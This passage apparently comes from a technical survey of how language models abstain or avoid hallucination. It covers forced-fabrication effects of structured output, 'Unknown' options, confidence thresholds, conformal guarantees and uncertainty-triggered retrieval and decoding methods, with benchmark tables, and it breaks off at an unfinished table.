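Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a 95% probability and spreads the other 5% evenly over 365 dates. If the field accepts only a date, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and every date becomes 20 times as probable. The form then contains a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and nothing in it shows that the model would otherwise have abstained. This restriction is equivalent to subtracting an infinitely large constant from the logits of the abstaining tokens, the reverse of the adjustment at the start of this section.

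A system could record $\alpha$, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the feasible mass, and treat a low value as a warning, though a low value may only mean that the model was more likely to open with a sentence than with a bracket. In a toy example from that paper, the feasible mass stayed below 0.53 and was near zero for the early tokens.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured what models do when a form asks for information that does not exist. The input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The question was how people had reacted. Thirteen models answered in free text, in a JSON form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty (null) value, and in a form with required fields. In this test the prompt described the form, but the decoder did not enforce it. The table gives the share of responses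 that invented a reaction, for some of the models:

| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results support this, but no other model changed as much. All nine open-weight models invented reactions 100% of the time when the fields were required, but they had already done so in 65% to 100% of their free-text answers. Haiku's 0% doesn't show that the form worked, because the model broke the format every time and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields.

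Usman then enforced the format through constrained decoding for five open-weight models. The format allowed "insufficient evidence" and null values, but each model still invented a reaction in all 40 trials. None used these values in the three fields that described the reaction. Two models used them in a fourth field, about how controversial the post was, in 12 trials altogether. An abstaining value in the format therefore has little effect if the model gives it a low probability. Adding a constant to its logit would show how close the models came to choosing it.

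The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's complaint from a call with no transcript. It chose a specific mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials, usually "frustrated", but in the quotation field, which accepted any text, it always wrote that no quote was available. When the transcript was present, it filled in every field correctly. Guessing a mood from a high-priority ticket is less of a fabrication than inventing a birthday, so these rates may not carry over to other facts.

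### An "Unknown" option can cause abstention

Giving a model a way to abstain can also make it decline questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on two sets of true-or-false logic problems. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the sets. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

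Using "Triangular" or "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. The researchers conclude that the presence of the extra option, not its meaning, triggers the abstention. But one model's explanation of its answer described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. In a logic problem, a third option beside true and false suggests "cannot be determined", whatever it is called.

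The researchers also removed the "I don't know" option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. They would score about this well if they knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest. At that accuracy, answering would raise the average score if each wrong answer lost 1 point but lower it if each lost 3, so abstaining was not always a mistake.

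The written reasoning provides stronger evidence that some abstentions were unnecessary. According to a classifier run on the reasoning, the model had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of abstentions but still answered "Unknown."

### Second Guess: watching whether the answer changes

*Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses the extra option to test whether the model's answer is stable. The system asks a four-option question twice, inserting "I don't know" at a random position the second time. It returns the answer if the model picks the same one both times and abstains otherwise.

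They tested this on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On average, wrong answers fell from 40.3 to 20.1 per 100 questions, and correct answers fell by 9.3. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 12 wrong answers and 18 correct ones.

The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen3 4B changed only 2 of its wrong answers to that option but 21 to a different specific answer. The method therefore works mainly because a small edit to the question changes weakly held answers. Reshuffling the four original options might work just as well, but none of the baselines tests this.

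In the comparison, an entropy threshold removed only 8.3 wrong answers and 4.6 correct ones. Aravindan and Kejriwal set that threshold in advance, so it withheld less than half as many answers as Second Guess. The answers it withheld were wrong almost as often, about 64% of the time compared with 68% for Second Guess. Second Guess probably still has some advantage, since this percentage usually falls as a method withholds more answers.

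## Withholding answers below a confidence threshold

The entropy threshold that Aravindan and Kejriwal used as a baseline is an example of selective answering. The model answers every question, a separate step gives each answer a confidence score, and the system shows the answer only if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know". A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers risk. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model, but selective answering cannot correct a wrong answer.

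### Four kinds of confidence score

The cheapest score is the probability of the answer itself. This shrinks with length: if every token has a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 20-token answer 0.36. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, warn that it becomes a poor sign of correctness in long answers. Averaging the log-probability over the answer's $n$ tokens reduces the problem:

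$$s_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Another score, known as P(True), uses the model's own judgment. The system shows the model its answer in a new prompt, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

$$s_{\text{P(True)}} = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}$$

Agreement among samples can also serve as a confidence score, measured by semantic entropy or by the number of samples that match the greedy answer. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It needs training answers labeled right or wrong, but adds almost no computation once trained.

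Zhang and colleagues, who compared TruthRL with semantic entropy, tested these scores on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average rejection precision, the share of withheld answers that were wrong. Each score was used to withhold the same number of answers. The figure for random withholding is the models' average error rate, which can be calculated from the published results.

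| Score | Rejection precision |
|---|---|
| Random withholding | 55% |
| Mean log-probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |

Probes did about as well as semantic entropy, with an average risk of 31.5% against 31.3% at the same coverage.

Mean log-probability was hardly better than chance, probably because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. The final answer has usually appeared in that reasoning already, so the model gives its tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. This may be why *OpenHalDet* reports the opposite ranking, with a token-probability score ahead of semantic entropy.

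Training a model to judge answers improves on P(True). In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3 14B on 8,000 of the model's own answers to predict which were correct. They used 500 other questions to convert both methods' scores into calibrated probabilities. Without this step, P(True) was far too confident. At a threshold of 0.65, both methods let through answers to about 40% of TriviaQA questions, but the risk was 16.2% with the trained judge and 23.0% with P(True). At 0.85, P(True) let through answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions, while the trained judge let through 21% with a risk of 11.3%.

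### Models' own use of confidence

Models also seem to rely on confidence when they abstain without an external threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice. They first made GPT-4o pick an answer and recorded the calibrated probability it gave that answer, then asked again with a fifth option to abstain. This confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

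One experiment tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the model's activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages when the model answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, on 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

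This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstaining option, so the difference they added could partly represent a willingness to abstain.

The models also used their confidence inefficiently. When GPT-4o could abstain, its correct answers fell from 63.7 to 30.0 per 100 questions and its wrong answers fell from 36.3 to 13.4. Its risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, therefore fell only from 36% to 31%. Its recorded confidence scored 0.90 at separating right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance. If it separated them equally well on these questions, a confidence threshold with the same coverage would have had a risk of at most about 19%. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned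 that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt does not reliably make a model apply it. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when the stated threshold was only about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%.

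### Conformal abstention

Developers usually want a limit on errors rather than a particular threshold. Conformal abstention converts one into the other using questions with known answers. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions of the kind the system will receive.
2. Have the model answer each one, and score the answer, for example by its agreement with ten random samples.
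3. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, count the wrong answers $W(\lambda)$ that the system would release. A withheld answer does not count as an error.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 calibration questions and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the system may release at most 19 wrong answers. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next question produces an error.

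The probability that the system releases a wrong answer to a new question is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds for any score, because a poor score only leads to more abstention. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

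This guarantee limits wrong answers to a fraction $\alpha$ of all questions, so the risk, which is the error rate among released answers, can be higher than $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the system receives 1,000 questions. It may release 100 wrong answers, and if it answers only 200 questions, half of its answers can be wrong. In general, the guarantee limits risk to $\alpha$ divided by coverage.

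If a model gets half of all questions wrong and its confidence score is no better than random, conformal abstention can still limit wrong answers to 10% of questions by withholding about 80% of the answers. This meets the target, but about half of the answers it gives are still wrong. Terven and colleagues also distinguish between the error rate over all questions and the error rate among the answers given. A system that never answers also satisfies the guarantee, for any $\alpha$.

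### Limiting the error rate among released answers

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit risk itself. If a threshold releases $m$ calibration answers and $e$ of them are wrong, the observed risk is $e/m$, but the true risk could be higher. Their simpler formula adds a safety margin:

$$\frac{e}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} \le \alpha$$

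For a single threshold fixed in advance, the left side is at least as high as the true risk with probability $1-\delta$. The system uses the lowest confidence threshold that passes. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a target of 10%, a threshold that gives 25 errors in 500 released answers fails, because the 5% error rate plus the margin is 10.5%. With 50 errors in 1,000 released answers, the total is 8.9%, so the threshold passes.

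They used semantic entropy as the score and divided the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are the results on TriviaQA with a second formula, which has a tighter margin:

| Model | Risk if it answers everything | Coverage at 5% target | Coverage at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% |
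| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 57% |

At the 5% target, the method found no acceptable threshold in 34 of the 100 divisions for Qwen2.5 3B and in 99 for Vicuna. In those cases, it reports that the target is unattainable, which is more useful to a developer than a threshold that misses it.

The guarantee covers only what the grader counts as wrong. Here the grader marked an answer correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, and by this test Qwen2.5 7B had an error rate of 12.5%. The results of Zhang and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge, imply about 40% for the same model on the same benchmark. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but the similarity test probably also accepted many wrong answers.

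The experiments also departed from the theorem. The theorem requires a wider margin when the system tries many thresholds, but the published algorithm tries them all without widening the margin. For Vicuna 13B on another question set, the algorithm found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 divisions, and the average risk in those 14 was 5.5%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives one guarantee on how often the model answers and another on how often those answers are correct. On average across six data sets, 75.0% of the released answers were correct.

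### Removing doubtful claims from longer answers

Withholding a biography that contains twenty true claims and one invented date would discard the true claims too. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove individual claims. GPT-4 splits its answer into claims, each claim gets a score, and GPT-4 rewrites those above a threshold as a new text. The scoring method that worked best counted how many times a claim recurred in five other sampled answers.

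To set the threshold, they first find the safe threshold of each calibration answer, the lowest one at which every remaining claim is true. If an answer's highest-scoring false claim appeared in three of the five samples, its safe threshold is just above 3. They then sort the safe thresholds and take the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 49 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 40th lowest score. A new answer from the same source then has at least an 80% probability of containing no false claims.

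On biographies, removing claims below a confidence threshold raised the share of GPT-4's answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%, but removed about half of all claims. For a Canadian journalist, Michael Valpy, the filtered text kept details of his career but omitted his date and place of birth. Fewer claims were removed where GPT-4 made fewer errors. Factuality rose by about 15 points on Natural Questions when a quarter of the claims were removed, and by about the same on mathematics problems when a tenth were removed. These figures come from only 50 questions per data set, which the researchers checked by hand.

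The method removes many true claims because the guarantee is strict. One false claim makes a whole answer count as a failure, so a few high-scoring false claims in the calibration data raise the threshold for every later answer. Allowing a small share of false claims brought little improvement.

An answer whose claims have all been removed counts as a success, just as an abstention does in conformal abstention. If a 90% target leaves 50 of 100 answers empty, 10 of the other 50 may still contain errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how many answers were not empty and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. At high targets, they kept few of the true claims with every scoring method they tried. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring, and a small model trained to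 check whether a document supports a claim did as well with less than a hundredth of the computation.

A model can keep part of an uncertain claim by making it less specific. For example, it may be unsure that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, but sure that he was born in Kentucky, which is true whenever the full answer is. Mohri and Hashimoto derive their guarantee from this relationship, although their system only deletes claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites claims to be less specific. It could turn an uncertain birthday into "in the 1940s", although a user who asked for the day would still not have it. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, its answers became more factual as they became less specific.

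### Thresholds compared with training to abstain

The earlier comparison of TruthRL with semantic entropy, which credited TruthRL's lower risk to better answering, rests on a formula that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. If $r_0$ is the original model's error rate and $c$ the coverage, the risk is

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the rejection precision, measured on the original model's answers. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the published figures imply the following, per 100 questions:

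| | Semantic entropy threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Original wrong answers | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Wrong answers corrected (net) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers released | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Coverage | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The two methods withheld almost the same number of wrong answers, but TruthRL also corrected some of the other wrong answers. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, its net corrections averaged 5.07% of the answers given. One limitation is that nobody knows how many of the declined questions TruthRL would have answered correctly after training.

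If better answering explains the advantage, ordinary training for accuracy should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and then applied a threshold. They call this TAPS, short for Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select. They compared it with TruthRL and two other kinds of abstention training. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to state whether it is sure of its answer, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Each row gives average risk at the coverage of the method in the first column:

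| Method | Its own risk | Threshold on original model | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A semantic entropy threshold on the original model already performed better than R-Tuning and UCPO. TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That average advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where TAPS was about 5 points better, while on the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. The results therefore suggest that TAPS performs about as well as TruthRL but not clearly better.

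TAPS is much easier to adjust than TruthRL, because a developer can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining barely changes its coverage, except when the reward rises from −1 to −0.9. At −1, the same reward as for an error, the model answered nearly everything, and at −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly. Adding a threshold to TruthRL can lower its coverage but not raise it.

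### When a threshold stops working

A threshold that works on one kind of question can fail on another. Terven and colleagues moved their trained judge from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, without recalibrating it. A threshold of 0.65 should keep risk below 35%, and one of 0.85 should keep it below 15%, but on NQ-Open the risks were 45.7% and 33.8%. The judge still ranked answers fairly well, scoring 0.787 compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA. Much of the problem was therefore that the same probability no longer meant the same chance of being right.

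Strict grading exaggerates these error rates. The experimenters counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a listed reference, but in a review of 62 responses marked wrong, 40 were right. After they corrected the reviewed cases, the judge still scored slightly lower on NQ-Open than a system that never answers would. The scoring rule penalizes errors more heavily at higher thresholds.

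Conformal guarantees fail in the same way when the questions or answers change, because the new data are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims by Qwen3 4B, factuality fell short of the target when the target was high, most clearly on mathematics. Factuality also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with false ones selected to be convincing to a model. Including enough of these false claims in the calibration data restored factuality to the target but left many more answers empty. The test is deliberately hard, but users most need the filter to catch convincing false claims.

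Even if the questions don't change, a guarantee can hold on average but fail for a particular group. For example, a system meets a 90% target if all 80 of its answers about famous people are free of errors but only 10 of its 20 answers about obscure people are. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this limitation and cites an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of prompts. A developer would need to decide which groups matter before calibrating.

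Further training can weaken the confidence signal. Training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers in every setting that Zhang and colleagues tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, it often made log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, at a coverage of 74%, the risk with semantic entropy rose from 7.1% to 9.7% after training. The risk fell from 8.2% to 6.0% with a new probe trained on the updated model's activations. Developers therefore need to refit the probe and reset the threshold whenever they update the model.

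## Stopping, checking and looking things up while the answer is being written

A confidence threshold on a finished answer can only release the answer or withhold it. If the system checks the text while the model is still writing, it can also repair it. Most methods of this kind run the same loop:

1. Let the model write a token or a sentence.
2. Compute a warning signal, such as the lowest token probability in the sentence.
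3. If the signal stays within its limit, keep the text and continue.
4. Otherwise search for evidence, go back and replace an earlier word, or stop.

If the model never learned a person's birthday, a search may find it. Without a search, going back to revise the answer can only replace one guess with another, and stopping leaves the question unanswered.

### Repair has to reach the wrong word

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to name the Northern European country with the best scores since 2015 on PISA, an international test of school students. The reference answer is Estonia, but with greedy decoding the model began with "Finland" and went on to describe how consistently Finland had ranked near the top.

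If a checker flags the word "highest" later in that sentence, replacing it with "high" makes the claim milder but leaves the sentence about Finland, so the system has to go back to the first word. Adding a correction at the end is a poor substitute. With the END decoding method, the answer also opened with Finland, and only its last clause mentioned that Estonia had the highest reading score in 2018.

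After going back, the system must block the word "Finland" or add evidence to the prompt, because greedy decoding would otherwise produce the same word again. The system also has to find the right position to go back to. Chakrabarti found that token entropy rises briefly at the start of an error, which suggests choosing the position where it was highest. This fails if the model gave the wrong word a high probability, because entropy would then be low at that position.

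Dynamic self-verify decoding (DSVD), a 2025 method, goes back to correct the text when it detects a wrong token. Ryu and colleagues object that the same model both checks and corrects the text, so it may be unable to fix an error made with high confidence.

### Searching when a draft looks doubtful

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, an early method that searches only when the model seems unsure. It handles each sentence as follows:

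1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the system keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise it turns the draft into a search query, leaving out the tokens with a probability below a second limit, $\beta$.
4. It puts the documents it finds at the start of the prompt, and the model writes the sentence again.

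The third step keeps the guess out of the search query. If the draft is "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" (he attended the University of Delaware), a search for the whole sentence may return pages about the wrong university. One version removes the doubtful words and searches for "Joe Biden attended". In another, a second model turns the doubtful words into a question, "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

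The model rewrites the whole sentence, so it can correct any wrong word in it, but it cannot correct errors in sentences the system has already accepted.

The trigger has the usual weaknesses of token probability. It can set off a search when the model is only uncertain about wording, and it misses misconceptions the model is confident about. But a false alarm does less harm here than in abstention, because it causes one unnecessary search instead of losing a correct answer. Developers can therefore make the trigger more sensitive.

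Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family on up to 500 examples from each of four tasks, and report that it matched or beat the alternatives on all four. Some of those alternatives also searched repeatedly, for example every 16 tokens or after every sentence, so comparing FLARE with them tests when to search and what to search for, not whether new evidence helps. To measure that, an experimenter could have the model rewrite each doubtful sentence without any documents, since any improvement that remained would come from the extra computation.

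Later methods mostly changed the signal. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) lists successors that use entropy and attention weights (DRAGIN), changes in entropy (ETC) or internal activations (SeaKR). It objects that all these signals come from the model itself and may not show whether the text is correct, so it estimates uncertainty from the pretraining text instead. Complex signals may also be unnecessary. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of 35 methods in which simple uncertainty measures often matched or outperformed complex ones.

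A current successor, *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), uses a simple measure. The model drafts a complete answer of $T$ tokens, and the system searches if the average negative log-probability is too high:

$$u = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid \text{question}, a_1 \dots a_{t-1})$$

In tests with Qwen2.5 models, a higher limit let more questions skip the search, and the accuracy of answers written without a search fell steadily. The score therefore separates safer answers from riskier ones, but an average can hide one doubtful word. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a $u$ of 0.48. If a 20-token answer has one token at 0.2 and the rest at 0.95, $u$ is only 0.13. With a limit of 0.3, the system would search in the first case but not the second, while FLARE's rule would trigger a search in both.

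*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness in FLARE's drafts. The model writes them from left to right, so one early error can turn the rest of the draft, and therefore the query, toward the wrong subject. In the PISA example, the words after "Finland" may all have high probabilities, so removing the doubtful ones could still leave a query about Finland's results. The paper proposes SARDI, a method that uses diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining a rough version over many steps. SARDI searches again as the draft changes.

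### Stored answers instead of documents

Retrieval-augmented decoding (RAD) looks up earlier predictions rather than documents. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, start with as few as ten questions that have verified answers. They run the model over each answer and store its next-token logits at every position, together with an embedding of the preceding eight tokens. When the model answers a new question, RAD does the following at each step:

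1. Compute an embedding of the last eight tokens.
2. Find all stored contexts with a similarity above a limit, such as 0.7.
3. Average their logits, giving more similar contexts more weight.
4. Multiply this average by a constant between 0 and 1, add it to the model's own logits, and take the top token.

If no stored context is similar enough, RAD uses ordinary greedy decoding for that step. In one example, the model had written "The" and gave several continuations almost equal probability. Greedy decoding produced the wrong answer, "The Yeti", while RAD produced the right one, "The coelacanth". On TruthfulQA, RAD changed 37% of tokens in the quarter of steps with the highest entropy and almost none in the half with the lowest.

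Some of the gain depends on stored contexts identical to the current one. With Qwen2.5 7B, the results were:

| Test | Greedy | RAD | RAD without identical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truth × informativeness | 52.3% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| WikiQA, truth × informativeness | 68.7% | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| Alpaca, truth × informativeness | 56.4% | 57.8% | 56.6% |
| Dialogue, hallucination rate | 20.6% | 20.2% | 21.2% |

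Without identical contexts, most of the improvement disappears on TruthfulQA and Alpaca, but not on WikiQA. An identical context does not necessarily contain the answer to the test question, since eight matching tokens can be a stock phrase. In a stricter test, where the stored answers come from a different benchmark, the average gain on TruthfulQA over four models falls from 2.9 to about 1.7 points, and the gain on WikiQA falls from 1.3 to 0.3.

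RAD runs the model only once and adds a lookup of about 5 milliseconds per token, so extra computation can hardly explain its gains. The verified answers add very little information. For example, they would supply an obscure person's birthday only if that birthday were among them.

### Allowing only the words a knowledge base supports

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, propose a much stricter use of outside knowledge. At each step, a checking program called an oracle consults a knowledge base and marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden. The model writes the most probable allowed token, and stops if there is none. A second version also adds up the probability of the allowed tokens, called the safe mass:

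$$\pi_t = \sum_{w \in S_t} P(w \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

where $S_t$ is the set of allowed tokens. If the set is empty or the safe mass is below a limit, the system searches for documents and updates the oracle. If that brings no improvement, it abstains.

Suppose the model has written "She was born on" and assigns equal probability to all 365 dates. If the knowledge base gives 4 May, only that date is allowed and the first version writes it. If the knowledge base has no entry and the oracle forbids unsupported dates, nothing is allowed. The second version then searches and abstains if it finds nothing. But it can also abstain when the knowledge base has the answer, because the safe mass of the correct date is only 1/365, or 0.27%. A limit on safe mass can therefore block the answers for which the model most needs the knowledge base.

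The method guarantees that the text stays consistent with the knowledge base if the oracle is sound, meaning that it never allows a token that would make the text inconsistent. The text can still be false. If the knowledge base has the wrong birthday, the system will give that birthday. Alpay and Alakkad also assume in some results that the oracle is complete, meaning that it never forbids a true continuation. If the oracle is incomplete, the system cannot write some true answers.

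Both conditions are hard to meet in ordinary prose. The oracle has to judge unfinished sentences, and "She was born" is neither true nor false yet. It also has to judge every token in the vocabulary at each step. The paper estimates that a 128-token answer would take 256 seconds with a simple implementation and 7.7 seconds with caching and batching. Its accuracy figures, 72% without the method and 89% with it, were assumed for a worked example, not measured.

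### A small model that corrects a large one

Speculative decoding normally only saves time. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one by one and leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. In *SFAD*, Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) also use the small model to correct the large one. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on about 36,000 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers, so that it follows a supplied document closely, and combined it with Qwen3 14B.

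The warning signal, which they call epistemic friction, is high when the models disagree and the small one is sure:

$$F = \text{JSD}(p_{\text{large}}, p_{\text{small}}) \times \left(1 - \frac{H(p_{\text{small}})}{\log |V|}\right)^{2}$$

When friction is below 0.5, the system uses ordinary speculative decoding. Above 0.5, it raises the large model's logits toward the small model's for plausible tokens that the small model scores higher. In one case, a divergence of 0.89 and a certainty of 0.97 gave a friction of 0.86, so the system adjusted the logits.

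The certainty factor can be fairly high even when the small model is unsure. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a small model that spreads its probability evenly over ten names still has a certainty of 0.65. A divergence of 0.8 would then be enough to trigger a correction, even though the small model is close to guessing.

The table gives the share of exact matches when the models answered from supplied text, with AdaCAD for comparison:

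| Question set | Qwen3 14B | AdaCAD | SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.9% | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| HotpotQA | 41.8% | 45.6% | 52.2% |
| PopQA | 78.2% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| Relative time | 1.00 | 2.15 | 0.82 |

SFAD took less time than the large model alone, so longer computation does not explain its accuracy. But SFAD includes a model with specialized training, which AdaCAD does not need, so the comparison tests more than the decoding rule. Training the large model on the same 36,000 pairs would show how much the decoding rule contributes. Chen and colleagues also report a speedup of 2.48 times on a separate set of 200 cases, much more than the 18% saving in time in this comparison. Like other methods that favor the document, SFAD would tend to reproduce an error in it.

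### A warning signal from inside the model

DESCAPE, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, uses no outside evidence. It tries to avoid the wrong word before the model commits to it. To find the layers that matter most for facts, the researchers switched off the MLP blocks, components that help models recall facts, in a few neighboring layers at a time. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 12 to 18 mattered most. The signal for a candidate token $v$ compares the normal model with one whose blocks in those layers are off:

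$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

$\delta$ is the log-ratio used in contrastive decoding, which always favors tokens with a higher value. DESCAPE favors higher values only up to a point, because Ryu and colleagues found unusually high values more often at hallucinated tokens than at others. It adds 0.3 to a token's log-probability if $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts $0.5(\delta - 3)$ if $\delta$ is above 3. Suppose "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 5, while "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 and a $\delta$ of 2. Finland's score is −1.69 and Estonia's is −0.90, so Estonia ranks first. A beam search of width 5 uses these scores, and a small trained network estimates $\delta$ so the system doesn't have to run the model twice.

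The share of supported statements in biographies (FActScore) was:

| Model | Greedy | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1% | 44.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7% | 41.4% | 40.8% |

Of the three models, only Llama showed the large gain, and the signal may not be the main cause. In a smaller test with Llama on 100 samples, DESCAPE scored 57.8% with its bonus and penalty switched off and 61.6% with them on, a difference of about 4 points compared with the larger gain of 20.

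On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative (from 69.9% to 78.2%) but slightly less truthful (from 62.9% to 62.0%). Small samples make such scores unstable. Two runs with the same settings on 100 TruthfulQA questions gave combined scores of 52.8% and 48.2%.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that DESCAPE does not distinguish between a fact that is missing from the model and one that the model stores but fails to use. It might therefore select a different birthday, but it has no rule for declining to answer.

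### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that working often contains signs of doubt, so a system can check the words as well as the probabilities. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on problems that lacked a necessary condition. A language model then judged whether the reasoning mentioned the missing condition and whether the final answer was an abstention.

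| Model and method | Mentions the gap | Abstains | Correct on complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
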